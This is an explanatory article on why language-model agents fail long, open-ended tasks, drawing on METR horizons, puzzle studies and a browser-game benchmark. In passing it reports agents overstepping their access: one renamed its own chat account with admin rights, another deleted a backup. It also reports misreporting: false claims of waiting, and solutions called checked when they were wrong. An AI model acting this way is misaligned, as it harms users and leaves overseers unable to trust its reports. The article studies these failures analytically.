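# Why language models struggle with long, open-ended tasks, and what their failures in games show

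## Long tasks and five explanations for failure

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text, first to predict the next piece of text and then to answer questions and follow instructions. Developers also use these models as agents, which act, look at the result and act again, sometimes for thousands of steps. Agents now write software, run experiments, browse the web and play video games, but their abilities are uneven. An agent that finishes a programming job that would take an expert a day may keep making moves in a puzzle long after it has become impossible to solve. A model that writes a fluent chapter of a novel may contradict a fact from a few pages earlier.

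METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents generally seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skill or knowledge needed for any single action. The reason is still disputed.

### How an agent works

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model receives an observation, such as a screenshot or the output of a command, and chooses an action. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the action and returns the result as the next observation. The harness also supplies tools and notes and limits which actions the model may take, so a score always reflects both the model and the harness.

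Between steps, the model retains only what the harness includes in its next input. The context window is the text and images that a model can take into account at one time. A long run produces more than fits, so the harness must drop or summarise older steps. Many agents save notes for themselves to preserve important information, but false notes persist as well as true ones. Researchers who study failures usually work from the trajectory, the full record of an agent's observations, reasoning and actions in one run.

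*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such trajectory. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat. It opened the user administration page, renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent its question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had copied nothing and its account still had the wrong name. The failure came from how the steps connected, since no single step was a familiar model error.

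### Long, constraining and open-ended tasks

A task can be long without being hard in this way. On its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gives the example of a thousand mathematics problems that take an hour each. METR counts this as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide the problems among themselves. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

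A long-horizon task is one whose outcome depends on many connected steps, so that early choices limit later ones. In the extreme case, an early choice leads to a dead end, a position from which the agent can no longer reach the goal without undoing moves or restarting. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that deleted a database backup before it had finished moving the data. When the move failed, the agent had no backup to restore.

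In an open-ended task, the agent has to decide what to do, in what order, and when the task is finished. Open-endedness is separate from how constraining a task is, meaning how much a mistake limits later choices. A chess problem has a fixed goal but can be lost by one careless move, whereas a request for a short poem leaves almost everything open, and a bad first line takes only a minute to rewrite. Research and running a business are both open-ended and constraining, which is one reason failures there are hard to diagnose.

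An agent that performs badly can produce a very long transcript on a short task, so the steps a task requires should be counted separately from the steps an agent takes. Wang, Bai and colleagues measure a task by the smallest number of effective actions that would complete it. By that measure, finding and buying a pair of wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions, even if an agent uses more. Wang, Wen and colleagues also distinguish required from actual length, and note that repeated failures can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty.

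### Compounding errors and repair

The simplest explanation for failure on long tasks is that small error rates compound. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and that one failed step ruins the task. Then an agent completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time, but a 1,000-step task only about four times in 100,000. It would need 99.9% reliability to have a 37% chance of completing the 1,000-step task. On this account, an agent can succeed at nearly all short tasks and fail at nearly all long ones without lacking any particular skill.

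The weak point is the assumption that one error ruins the task. Programmers make many mistakes and fix most of them. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine errors in ten. Unrepaired errors then occur on only 0.1% of steps, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. This calculation leaves out the extra steps that repairs take. Repair also works only while an error is reversible, so noticing the error doesn't help an agent that has reached a dead end and can neither undo its steps nor restart.

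Getting better at recovering from mistakes seems to account for a good part of models' recent progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the conference paper on METR's measurements, attributes the growth in what models can finish mainly to their being more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

When agents fail, they have often left an earlier mistake unrepaired. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six systems in which several agents work together. The original error occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared in the trajectory before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. These figures depend on annotations by Claude, a language model, though the team checked its results against human labels for most of the runs. The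 sample also excludes runs in which an agent caught its mistake and recovered, so it cannot show how often agents repair errors.

The assumption of independent steps is doubtful as well. Wang, Bai and colleagues tested two 2025 models, GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, on tasks that they lengthened in stages in four settings: web browsing, operating-system commands, databases and simulated robotics. Success rates held steady or declined gently over the first stages and then collapsed. The formula pⁿ doesn't produce a sudden collapse, because each added step removes the same fraction of the remaining chance of success. A collapse is more likely if an early mistake ruins the later steps that depend on it. However, the team lengthened the web and robotics tasks by joining independent tasks together, which by METR's standard does not make one long task, and performance collapsed soonest in those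 two settings. Some of the collapse may therefore come from handling several goals at once.

### How long a task models can finish

METR's measurements are the best-known attempt to quantify progress. Skilled contractors, with about five years of relevant experience on average, attempt most of the same tasks as the agents, and METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times. Each agent attempts every task six times. METR then fits the curve P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where P is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time and b sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The value h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It measures difficulty in human hours, not how long an agent can work unattended.

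According to the conference paper, the horizon doubled roughly every seven months from 2019, and the pace may have quickened since 2024. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and in May METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

The horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. METR put GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform*. For Claude Mythos Preview, Ramez Naam's essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) gives an 80% horizon of about four hours, which appears to be a rough reading of METR's chart.

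The two GPT-5 figures also don't fit the compounding model. If the number of steps grows in proportion to human time and every step carries the same risk, the 80% horizon would be a little under a third of the 50% horizon, or about 44 minutes. The measured value is far shorter. On an eight-hour task, however, METR's curve gives GPT-5 about a 25% chance of success, while compounding would give it about 9%. The likely reason for the mismatch is that something about the individual task, beyond its length, determines whether a model can do it. According to METR's web page, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A constant risk at every step would have produced mixed results on almost all of them.

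METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used for these figures. Cotra (2026), a METR staff member, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite has few very long tasks and that the human times for those are more often guesses. The best models also solve nearly all the tasks, so the suite can barely distinguish between them. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

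Each doubling is also not an equal step in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

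On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update added tasks that are more open-ended than those in the original suite and take people far longer. Progress remained exponential on some capabilities, but models were weaker where a task called for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Even there, models had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

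Most of METR's original tasks have clear instructions and a result that a program can check. Ordinary work is messier, and models do worse at it. OpenAI's own figures, reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, show that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research assignments unaided and 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones, up from 23% and 13% in March. Naam calculates that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and the OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The gap between these figures and METR's horizons is substantial, but it can't be measured exactly because the tasks and the ways of estimating human time differ. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on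 work from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

### Five candidate explanations

A horizon gives the length at which an agent tends to fail and leaves the cause open. Five explanations recur in the debate.

Poor generalisation means that a model fails to apply what it learned in training to situations that differ from the training examples. An agent with this problem does well in familiar settings but keeps using familiar moves where they no longer work.

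Planning means choosing actions by predicting what a sequence of them will lead to. An agent with weak planning may know every rule and see the whole position, yet pick a move that looks best now but makes the goal unreachable ten moves later.

State tracking means keeping an accurate record of a changing situation. Wang, Bai and colleagues separately label two ways it can fail. Information may drop out of the context window, or it may remain there while the model ignores it. In one of their examples, a user told an agent never to touch a set of payment tables, and the agent later proposed deleting an index on them even though the instruction was still in its context. A larger window would fix the first problem but might not fix the second.

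Poor perception means misreading the observation. An agent playing *Pokémon Red* from screenshots may mistake a wall for a doorway and walk into it, even if its plan is sound.

Self-assessment is judging whether one can do a task, is making progress, or has finished. An agent that does this poorly repeats an action that has never worked, or announces success too early.

The explanations can overlap, as they did in the run with Alex Turner. The agent made a bad plan to rename an account, then lost track of whom it had written to, and waited for 81 turns without noticing that nothing was happening. Wang, Bai and colleagues allow for this overlap by giving one trajectory several of their seven failure labels where needed. They conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer, and that larger models alone are unlikely to fix them. The second conclusion goes beyond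 the evidence, because labels applied afterwards describe only what a failure looked like, and the study does not test later, stronger models on the same tasks.

A more direct method is to give the agent one kind of help and see whether it then succeeds. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the main one.

| Main cause | Given the rules | Given a plan | Given better notes | Given a clearer image | Told that it is stuck |
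|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor generalisation | Partial gain | Large gain on this task, none on the next | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Weak planning | Little change | Large gain | Little change | Little change | Restarts, then errs again |
| Failed state tracking or memory | Little change | Gain fades as the agent loses its place | Large gain | Little change | Brief gain |
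| Poor perception | Little change | Little change | Little change, as notes repeat the misreading | Large gain | Little change |
| Poor self-assessment | Little change | Some gain if the plan includes checks | Little change | Little change | Large gain if recovery is possible |

Real results will be less clear-cut, because one kind of help often includes another. A written plan usually reveals some of the rules, and a message that the agent is stuck also gives it information about the position. Two faults can also hide each other. If an agent misreads the screen and also cannot plan, a clearer image may not improve its results.

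### Why researchers use games

Experiments of this kind are difficult in a real company, where nobody can run the same month twice. In a game, researchers can start an agent from the same position as often as they like and change only the notes or the image. The rules also determine the score, so no expert has to judge the work. For many puzzles, a separate program can check whether a position is still winnable, and so find the exact move that made the puzzle unwinnable.

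Games can also be long. A player of *Pokémon Red* must collect eight badges before the final battles, which takes a person many hours. Success late in the game depends on the team and items the player gathered earlier.

Games are convenient tests, but most fix the goal in advance, so researchers learn little from them about how an agent would choose its own. Popular games also have published walkthroughs, which a model may have seen in training, so a good score may partly reflect memory. Small puzzles avoid some of these problems because researchers can invent new ones, state all the rules in a few lines of text, and use no images that the agent could misread.

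## Small puzzles and the argument from poor generalisation

In April 2025 the writer Kaj Sotala published *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, an essay on simple tasks that leading language models got wrong, many of which he thought a schoolchild could do. His examples included a sliding puzzle, games of tic-tac-toe, an instruction to ask only one question at a time, and slips of logic in fiction. Sotala granted that a little extra training would fix any one of these failures. But he argued that if models still needed special training for each new task after training on many similar ones, they were not generalising from what they had learned, and would also fail at the new problems that any general intelligence has to handle.

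The argument from poor generalisation depends on why a model fails an easy puzzle. The model may not apply what it has learned, but it may also lose track of the pieces or never check its answer. The sliding puzzle is small enough that researchers can try to tell these causes apart.

### Six pieces on nine squares

Sotala gave several models the starting board below and asked for the smallest number of moves that would produce the target board. A piece can move one square up, down, left or right into an empty square.

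```
Start                          Target

Sun      Leaf     (empty)      Snake    Star     Flower
Bell     Snake    Star         (empty)  Sun      (empty)
(empty)  Flower   (empty)      Leaf     (empty)  Bell
```

The pieces start a total of 15 squares from their targets (Sun 2, Leaf 3, Bell 3, Snake 2, Star 2 and Flower 3). Each move brings one piece at most one square closer, so every solution takes at least 15 moves. A reader of the essay found a 15-move solution by hand: Bell down, Snake left, Flower right, Star up, Flower up, Bell right twice, Leaf down twice, Leaf left, Sun right, Sun down, Star left, Flower up, Snake up.

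GPT-4.5 claimed that the minimum was 30 moves and described its solution as "carefully reasoned and optimized", but no legal solution has 30 moves. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard, each move takes a piece to the other colour. Leaf, Bell and Flower must end on the opposite colour from the one they started on, so each moves an odd number of times, while the other three each move an even number of times. The total is therefore always odd, so GPT-4.5 must have miscounted or made an illegal move.

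Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning at length before answering, reported that it had double-checked its solution. Its seventh move sent Snake left into a square that Flower occupied. Snake then disappeared from Claude's drawing of the board, and when it came back, Star was missing. When Sotala asked about the move, Claude reworded it, but the move was still illegal. DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 all moved a piece diagonally at some point. All four acknowledged the error when he pointed it out, but Grok did not attempt a new solution.

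Claude succeeded when Sotala instead began with a general question. He described a sliding puzzle with three empty squares, without giving the boards, and asked how to find the shortest solution. Claude named a suitable algorithm. Sotala then sent the same two boards, and Claude wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution. One standard method is breadth-first search, which lists every position one move from the start, then every position two moves away, and so on until the target appears. Six pieces on nine squares have only 60,480 possible arrangements, so a computer finishes almost at once.

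The general question gave Claude no new information about the puzzle. Claude already had the method available but didn't apply it until something prompted it to think about methods, which is a failure of generalisation in the ordinary sense. However, Claude also had to keep track of the board in its own text in the first attempt, which it did badly, while the program kept track of it in the second. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the failure came from choosing a poor method and how much from tracking the board badly. Asking about the method first and then forbidding code would have separated the two.

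People find the puzzle awkward in text as well. The reader who found the 15-move solution imitated a language model by using only typed text, with no pictures or copying and pasting. The reader forgot that Star had moved, drew the board wrongly and tried to move a piece into an occupied square. The models lacked the reader's habit of noticing these mistakes and going back.

### Repeated losses and the template account

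Sotala quotes a player who beat OpenAI's o1 at tic-tac-toe again and again in a single conversation. The player won by making a fork, a position with two threats of which the opponent can block only one. The earlier games were still in the conversation, so o1 had a record of how it had lost. It changed its play seemingly at random, and some of its new attempts were mirror images of ones that had failed. In the last game, the player made another fork but deliberately left o1 a winning move, and o1 resigned instead of taking the win. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost in a similar way.

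Sotala explains such failures with an account from Thane Ruthenis, whose essay *A Bear Case* (2025) predicts that no known line of progress will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of human intellectual work. According to Ruthenis, people build a detailed model of the problem in front of them. A language model instead retrieves the most similar problem it has stored, a "template", fills in some details and solves that. Progress then means storing more templates and matching them more closely. Ruthenis compares this to covering an irregular shape with ready-made paper cut-outs when one could colour it in with a pencil. Enough cut-outs will cover any shape closely, but a complicated shape needs a very large number of them. He accepts that templates could eventually match human reliability, and doubts only that reaching that point would be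 practical.

The account fits many of Sotala's examples. When Claude acted as a coach, it kept asking several questions at once, as coaches often do, even after being told to ask exactly one. In an example from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, o1 twice claimed to have removed an outdated function from code that still contained it. Sotala suggests that the model was following a template for fixing code that didn't include checking whether the fix had been made. He explains several of his fiction examples the same way.

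All of these explanations were offered after the failures. To test the account, someone would have to predict which problems are too unlike any template for a model to solve, and nobody has a good way to measure that difference. The forum writer eggsyntax made this point in reply to Sotala, arguing that there is no clear boundary between familiar and unfamiliar problems for a model trained on a large share of human writing.

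Templates can also be very abstract. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced most or all of the content words in passages with nonsense. Language models could still work out the meaning, turning "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair", for example. The models had no stored meanings for the nonsense words, so they had to rely on the structure of the language. If pattern matching can do this, a system that only matches patterns may still cope with a good deal of novelty, and the template account is little help in predicting where it will fail.

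### Newer models and the value of a later success

Within days, readers of Sotala's essay reported that other models could solve the sliding puzzle. OpenAI's o1 and o3 each wrote a breadth-first search and found the answer, 15 moves. The newly released o4-mini-high also answered 15 and listed valid moves on request, though it cited a search as proof and missed the simple argument from distances. Gemini 2.5 Pro described breadth-first search correctly but never ran it, and still claimed that the search had reached the target at 23 moves.

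Tic-tac-toe play also improved. After GPT-5's release in August 2025, a commenter found that the standard version still lost to the usual fork, but the version that reasons at length blocked it and won. Progress varied by game. Another commenter played chess against three models and found that o4-mini-high allowed checkmate within its first six moves, while the older GPT-4o played 24 good moves before it lost track of the pieces. These reports cover one or two games each.

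In reply to Sotala, eggsyntax argued that it is very hard to tell whether a model is incapable of a task or merely unreliable at it. A handful of attempts is too few to tell, since a model that solves a puzzle 20% of the time has about a one in three chance of failing five times in a row. The difference matters because unreliable performance often improves with the next model.

That had happened to an earlier essay by eggsyntax, *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, which discussed failures at planning, scheduling and unfamiliar visual puzzles. Four months later, after o1-preview came out, eggsyntax added an update on its much better results in blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. The model also did better on a version that disguises the familiar wording. This is hard for the template account to explain, since disguising a problem should make its template harder to find.

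Another commenter replied that people generalise badly too. In psychology experiments, people who have learned to solve a puzzle often fail to recognise the same puzzle under different names. The commenter argued that people succeed when they think carefully and remember what they learned, and that developers could give models both abilities.

Sotala had been about 70% confident that reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, would leave the overall picture unchanged. During this exchange he lowered that to at most 30%. Models could often recognise a mistake once he pointed it out, so he thought that training them to ask general questions, such as whether anything contradicted an earlier statement, might catch the mistakes in most of his examples. This suggests that the failures come less from missing knowledge than from poor self-assessment.

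He had also written that later success on his tasks would provide "zero evidence" that models could reach AGI, because developers might train models on the tasks after reading the essay. Whether this is right depends on what the model was trained on. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model generalises well, and that a model which generalises well would solve a new puzzle 90% of the time, while one that doesn't would solve it 30% of the time. After one success, their estimate should rise from 50% to 75%. If the developer has trained the model on that exact puzzle, both kinds of model might succeed 90% of the time, and a success should leave the estimate at 50%.

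Sotala's claim therefore holds only for models that trained on his examples. It can't apply to o1, which OpenAI had released before he published. He would have counted a failure by o1 as evidence against the model, so its success has to count a little in its favour. But the success shows only that o1 recognised a search problem and could write the program.

In his reply to eggsyntax, Sotala restated the claim as a prediction that models trained to do all these tasks would still show puzzling weaknesses in other important ones. A later comment under the essay described one such weakness. The user reported that Claude Opus 4 had repeatedly faulted messages for breaking a ten-sentence maximum because they contained fewer than ten sentences. But every imperfect system fails at something, so nobody can test the prediction without a list of tasks and an expected failure rate. Nobody appears to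 have published a retest of the sliding puzzle on models from 2026.

### The 8-puzzle without tools

Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, ran a more controlled test on a similar puzzle. The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one gap on a three-by-three board, and the solver slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. It has 181,440 solvable positions, the hardest of which need 31 moves. The study used 50 random positions, ten at each of five difficulty levels. Four models tried to solve them without running code: GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In the main test, a model had to return a complete list of moves.

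Given only the rules, GPT-5-Thinking solved about 8% of the puzzles. It solved 22% when given three worked examples, and only 30% even when the examples demonstrated a search procedure. Gemini solved one puzzle under any of these conditions and Llama solved none, mostly because they made illegal moves. It is hard to blame these failures on novelty, because the 8-puzzle is a standard example in artificial intelligence textbooks and the models' training data very probably included both the puzzle and ways of solving it.

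Schepanowski and Ling then gave the models up to three more attempts at each failed puzzle, starting from the last legal position. GPT-5-Thinking rose to 68% when it was also told what had gone wrong and how many moves the shortest remaining solution needed. Its successes averaged 24 minutes and 49 moves, when 21 moves would have been enough. Gemini and GPT-5-mini reached at most 18%, and both could get there when given the current board as a new puzzle, with no comment on their errors. An accurate board helped those two models as much as any advice did, which suggests that keeping track of the board was a large part of their trouble, although extra attempts alone would also have raised their scores.

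A final experiment was meant to test planning without state tracking. At every step, the model saw the current board, its previous move and a list of all legal moves, then chose a move from the list. It had 50 moves to solve the puzzle. No model solved any. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run, Gemini in 92% and Llama in 86%. GPT-5-mini usually wandered until it ran out of moves, making about 47 legal moves on average for a net gain of about six squares. Schepanowski and Ling concluded that the models were weak at planning even when they didn't have to track the board.

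The set-up is a poor test of planning. The model had to answer each request with a single number and saw no record of earlier moves except the last one, so it couldn't carry a plan from one step to the next. It could avoid undoing its last move, as the prompt asked, but it couldn't recognise a position it had visited a dozen moves earlier. GPT-5-Thinking had solved 30% of the puzzles when it could write out a whole solution, but it solved none when it was given a list of legal moves and had to choose one at a time. The list can't have made it worse at planning, so the drop must come at least partly from the format. The test would have been fairer if the model could keep a written plan and a list of visited positions.

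### *The Illusion of Thinking* and its critics

Researchers at Apple had run a better-known test a few months earlier, in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In checker jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line in at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The other two were a river-crossing puzzle and a version of blocksworld.

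Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. They analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The ordinary versions did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and neither solved any of the large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed completely, those models began to write less, although most were far below the token limit. Giving the models an explicit algorithm didn't help. The team concluded that the reasoning models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalise.

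Compounding errors alone could explain some of the collapse. Each added disc in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of finishing without a mistake. A model that gets 99% of its moves right would finish six discs 53% of the time, seven discs 28%, eight discs 8% and nine discs less than 1%. In the Apple experiments, the solutions Claude tried while reasoning were almost always wrong from eight discs upwards. Compounding would also explain why giving the model an algorithm didn't help, since it still had to carry out every step. It doesn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles grew.

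*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply whose acknowledgements credit Claude Opus with most of the writing, objected that the tests had confused reasoning with "typing". It suggested that models have some awareness of their own limits and may cut long answers short on purpose. The token limit can't account for the collapse at eight discs, because the puzzle takes 255 moves and the limit allows about 250 tokens for each. With 15 discs, the puzzle takes 32,767 moves and the limit allows fewer than two tokens for each, so a full list would not fit. A model might still stop early because it predicts that the answer will be long and repetitive. The comment recommended accepting solutions in other forms. A short program that prints the moves would show whether a model understands the puzzle without requiring it to list every move.

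The objection to the river-crossing puzzle is more damaging. Pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. For more than three pairs, the Apple team used a boat that holds three people, which is enough for four or five pairs but not for six or more. We can't judge a model's reasoning by its failure to solve an impossible puzzle, so the results for six or more pairs don't count as evidence. The objection doesn't affect the other three puzzles.

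In the version published at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, Shojaee and colleagues still describe using a three-person boat for any larger number of pairs. They added an appendix headed "Response to Main Criticisms" and kept the claim that accuracy collapses completely.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, drew much broader conclusions from the results. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published by Communications of the ACM, he called them bad news for anyone who hoped reasoning models would succeed where larger models had disappointed. He pointed out that a bright and patient seven-year-old can learn the Tower of Hanoi, and that a first-year programming student can write a program that solves it.

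The models' task differed from both the child's and the student's. A child moves real discs and can see their current position, and the student's program keeps track of them in the computer's memory. The models had to write out hundreds of moves with only their own text to work from. Models that can run code can also use the student's method, as o1 and o3 did with Sotala's puzzle. In the exchange with Sotala, eggsyntax had already cited Marcus for repeatedly pointing to failures that newer models overcame within months. Marcus has kept to his general view, writing in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that language models were still unreliable and that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027.

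## Puzzles that can become impossible to win

Some puzzles have dead ends, positions from which the player can no longer win, and the game may give no sign that the player has reached one. In a sliding puzzle, by contrast, the player can always take a move back, so a mistake only wastes time. To do well in a puzzle with dead ends, an agent has to look ahead before it moves. If it doesn't and gets stuck, it has to work out from the board that it has lost, then play differently on the next attempt.

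*LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 agents on puzzles of this kind in September 2026. It also put agents into identical lost positions and varied only the information they received. These experiments are some of the most direct evidence on why agents keep playing after they have lost.

### Six games and a one-sentence instruction

The benchmark has 114 levels in six games, which agents play in a web browser by looking at screenshots and clicking or dragging. Four of the games have no dead ends, though a poor move can make the solution longer. In Rush Hour, the player slides vehicles aside to let one reach the exit. In Truck Escape, the player sends vehicles off in an order that works. In Color Connect, the player joins matching pairs with paths that don't overlap, and in Maze Paint, the player slides through a maze until paint covers every cell.

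The other two games can become impossible to win. In Nut and Bolt, the player sorts coloured nuts into stacks of a single colour and can run out of room to move them. In Bolt Unscrew, the player moves screws between holes until every board has fallen off, and can run out of free holes. In both games, later moves stop working without any notice that the player has reached a dead end.

Zhang and colleagues group the levels into 16 objectives, such as Rush Hour on Hard. Most objectives consist of several levels, and an agent must solve each one to reach the next. The agent gets a single sentence telling it to complete every level of a game at a given difficulty, and has 60 minutes to do so. It must find the game in a menu, work out the rules and decide for itself when to restart. Many earlier game benchmarks restart a failed level automatically, so the agent never has to recognize that it has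 lost.

One human player completed all 16 objectives under the same conditions. The median objective took 204 clicks or drags. One Nut and Bolt level took 1,106, and the eight levels of Bolt Unscrew on Hard took 2,500.

### How a player loses at Bolt Unscrew

In a level of Bolt Unscrew, screws hold up a set of boards, and a few holes are empty. The player moves one screw at a time into an empty hole, and a board drops when no screw holds it.

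Empty holes are scarce. When only one is left, moving a screw into it helps if that screw was the only one holding up a board, because the board drops and can open up more holes. If a second screw still holds the board, the move fills the last hole and leaves the board in place. No screw can then move, so the level is lost, although the screen looks much as it did before.

The first level on Hard has 24 boards, and Zhang and colleagues verified a solution that takes 16 moves. They compared it with an agent's play from the same start:

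1. In the first three moves, the solution and the agent both remove four boards and keep two holes free.
2. The solution's fourth move drops three more boards and reopens a hole.
3. The agent fills the remaining holes without dropping anything, and gets stuck with 20 boards still attached.

The agent lost this way in 10 of 12 retries. Across all the Bolt Unscrew retries, agents made 73 moves with only one hole free, and 55 of those moves filled the hole and immediately lost the level. For 28 of those 55 moves, the agent had written that the move would release a board.

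Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents judge a move by the visible progress it makes and ignore the options it leaves, which would be a planning failure. But an agent could also wrongly expect a board to fall because it missed a second screw in the picture. They did not test agents with a clearer image or a text description of the board, so poor perception may have caused many of these losses.

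Agents show a related weakness in Maze Paint, even though its puzzles can't become impossible to win. The last unpainted cells often lie beyond painted ones, so the player has to make moves that paint nothing to reach them. In failed attempts, only 15% of agents' valid moves while working on the last fifth of the board painted a new cell, and 30% returned to an exact earlier position. In successful attempts, the figures were 50% and 6%. The comparison doesn't match attempts for difficulty, so the failed levels may simply have been harder.

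### What the agents completed

GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, had the best score, 91.7%. It completed 15 of the 16 objectives, failing only Bolt Unscrew on Hard, which no agent completed. The six games have equal weight and Bolt Unscrew has only two objectives, so failing one lowered the score by 8.3 percentage points.

Each agent attempted each objective once without code and once with permission to write and run programs. Seven of the ten general-purpose agents completed nothing above Medium difficulty without code. Four smaller models trained to operate graphical interfaces completed no objectives. The table shows some of the results.

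| Player | Objectives, no code | Objectives, with code | Bolt Unscrew Hard levels, no code | Bolt Unscrew Hard levels, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100% | – | 8 of 8 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.7% | 91.7% | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.8% | 80.0% | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.1% | 88.3% | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 56.7% | 70.6% | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 53.9% | 76.1% | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
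| GPT-5.6 Luna | 45.0% | 39.4% | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

An agent that runs code can copy the board into a program and search for a solution, as o1 and o3 did with Sotala's sliding puzzle. GPT-5.6 Sol solved nine of the ten Hard levels of Maze Paint without code before time ran out, and all ten in 18 minutes with code. Code raised the scores of six of the ten agents and lowered the scores of three others, partly because those three gave up more often.

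Code made little difference on Bolt Unscrew Hard. Zhang and colleagues describe search programs only for Maze Paint, Nut and Bolt, and Color Connect, where an agent can easily write the puzzle down as a grid or a set of lists. The boards and screws in Bolt Unscrew Hard are probably harder to copy accurately from a screenshot, which is another reason to suspect that perception was part of the problem.

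The human won Bolt Unscrew without always looking ahead, and 52 of their 69 attempts at its levels reached a dead end. Agents reached a dead end in 173 of 439 attempts, but a much larger share of their attempts were on Easy levels. The human also played much faster, making 2,500 clicks on the Hard levels within the hour. The median agent run without code had 100 tool calls, with about two clicks or drags per call. The human therefore had far more room for trial and error within a fixed time limit.

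The human changed approach sooner than Astra. On the fourth Hard level, both began by filling all four free holes without removing a board. The human then tried a different opening, removed 12 of the 14 boards on the second attempt and finished on the third. Astra with code reached the same kind of dead end, with no boards removed, on each of its first five attempts and finished on the eighth. Without code, Astra reached this level with only two minutes left, so it failed the objective partly for lack of time.

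On the hardest level of Nut and Bolt, Astra needed 65 changes to the stacks and no restarts, while the human needed 431 changes and 17 restarts. The human figures come from only one person. Nut and Bolt also has dead ends, so Astra can avoid them in some games. Zhang and colleagues suggest that finished stacks make progress visible in Nut and Bolt, whereas a free hole in Bolt Unscrew doesn't look like progress. The stacks are probably also easier to read.

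### Recognising a dead end

Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents notice that they have lost by putting GPT-5.6 Sol into 24 dead ends in the puzzle Bolt Unscrew, for five minutes each. Without help, Sol got back to a playable board in 8 runs, and it restarted promptly in only one. In 16 runs, it treated a rejected move as a missed click or tried the move again on another target.

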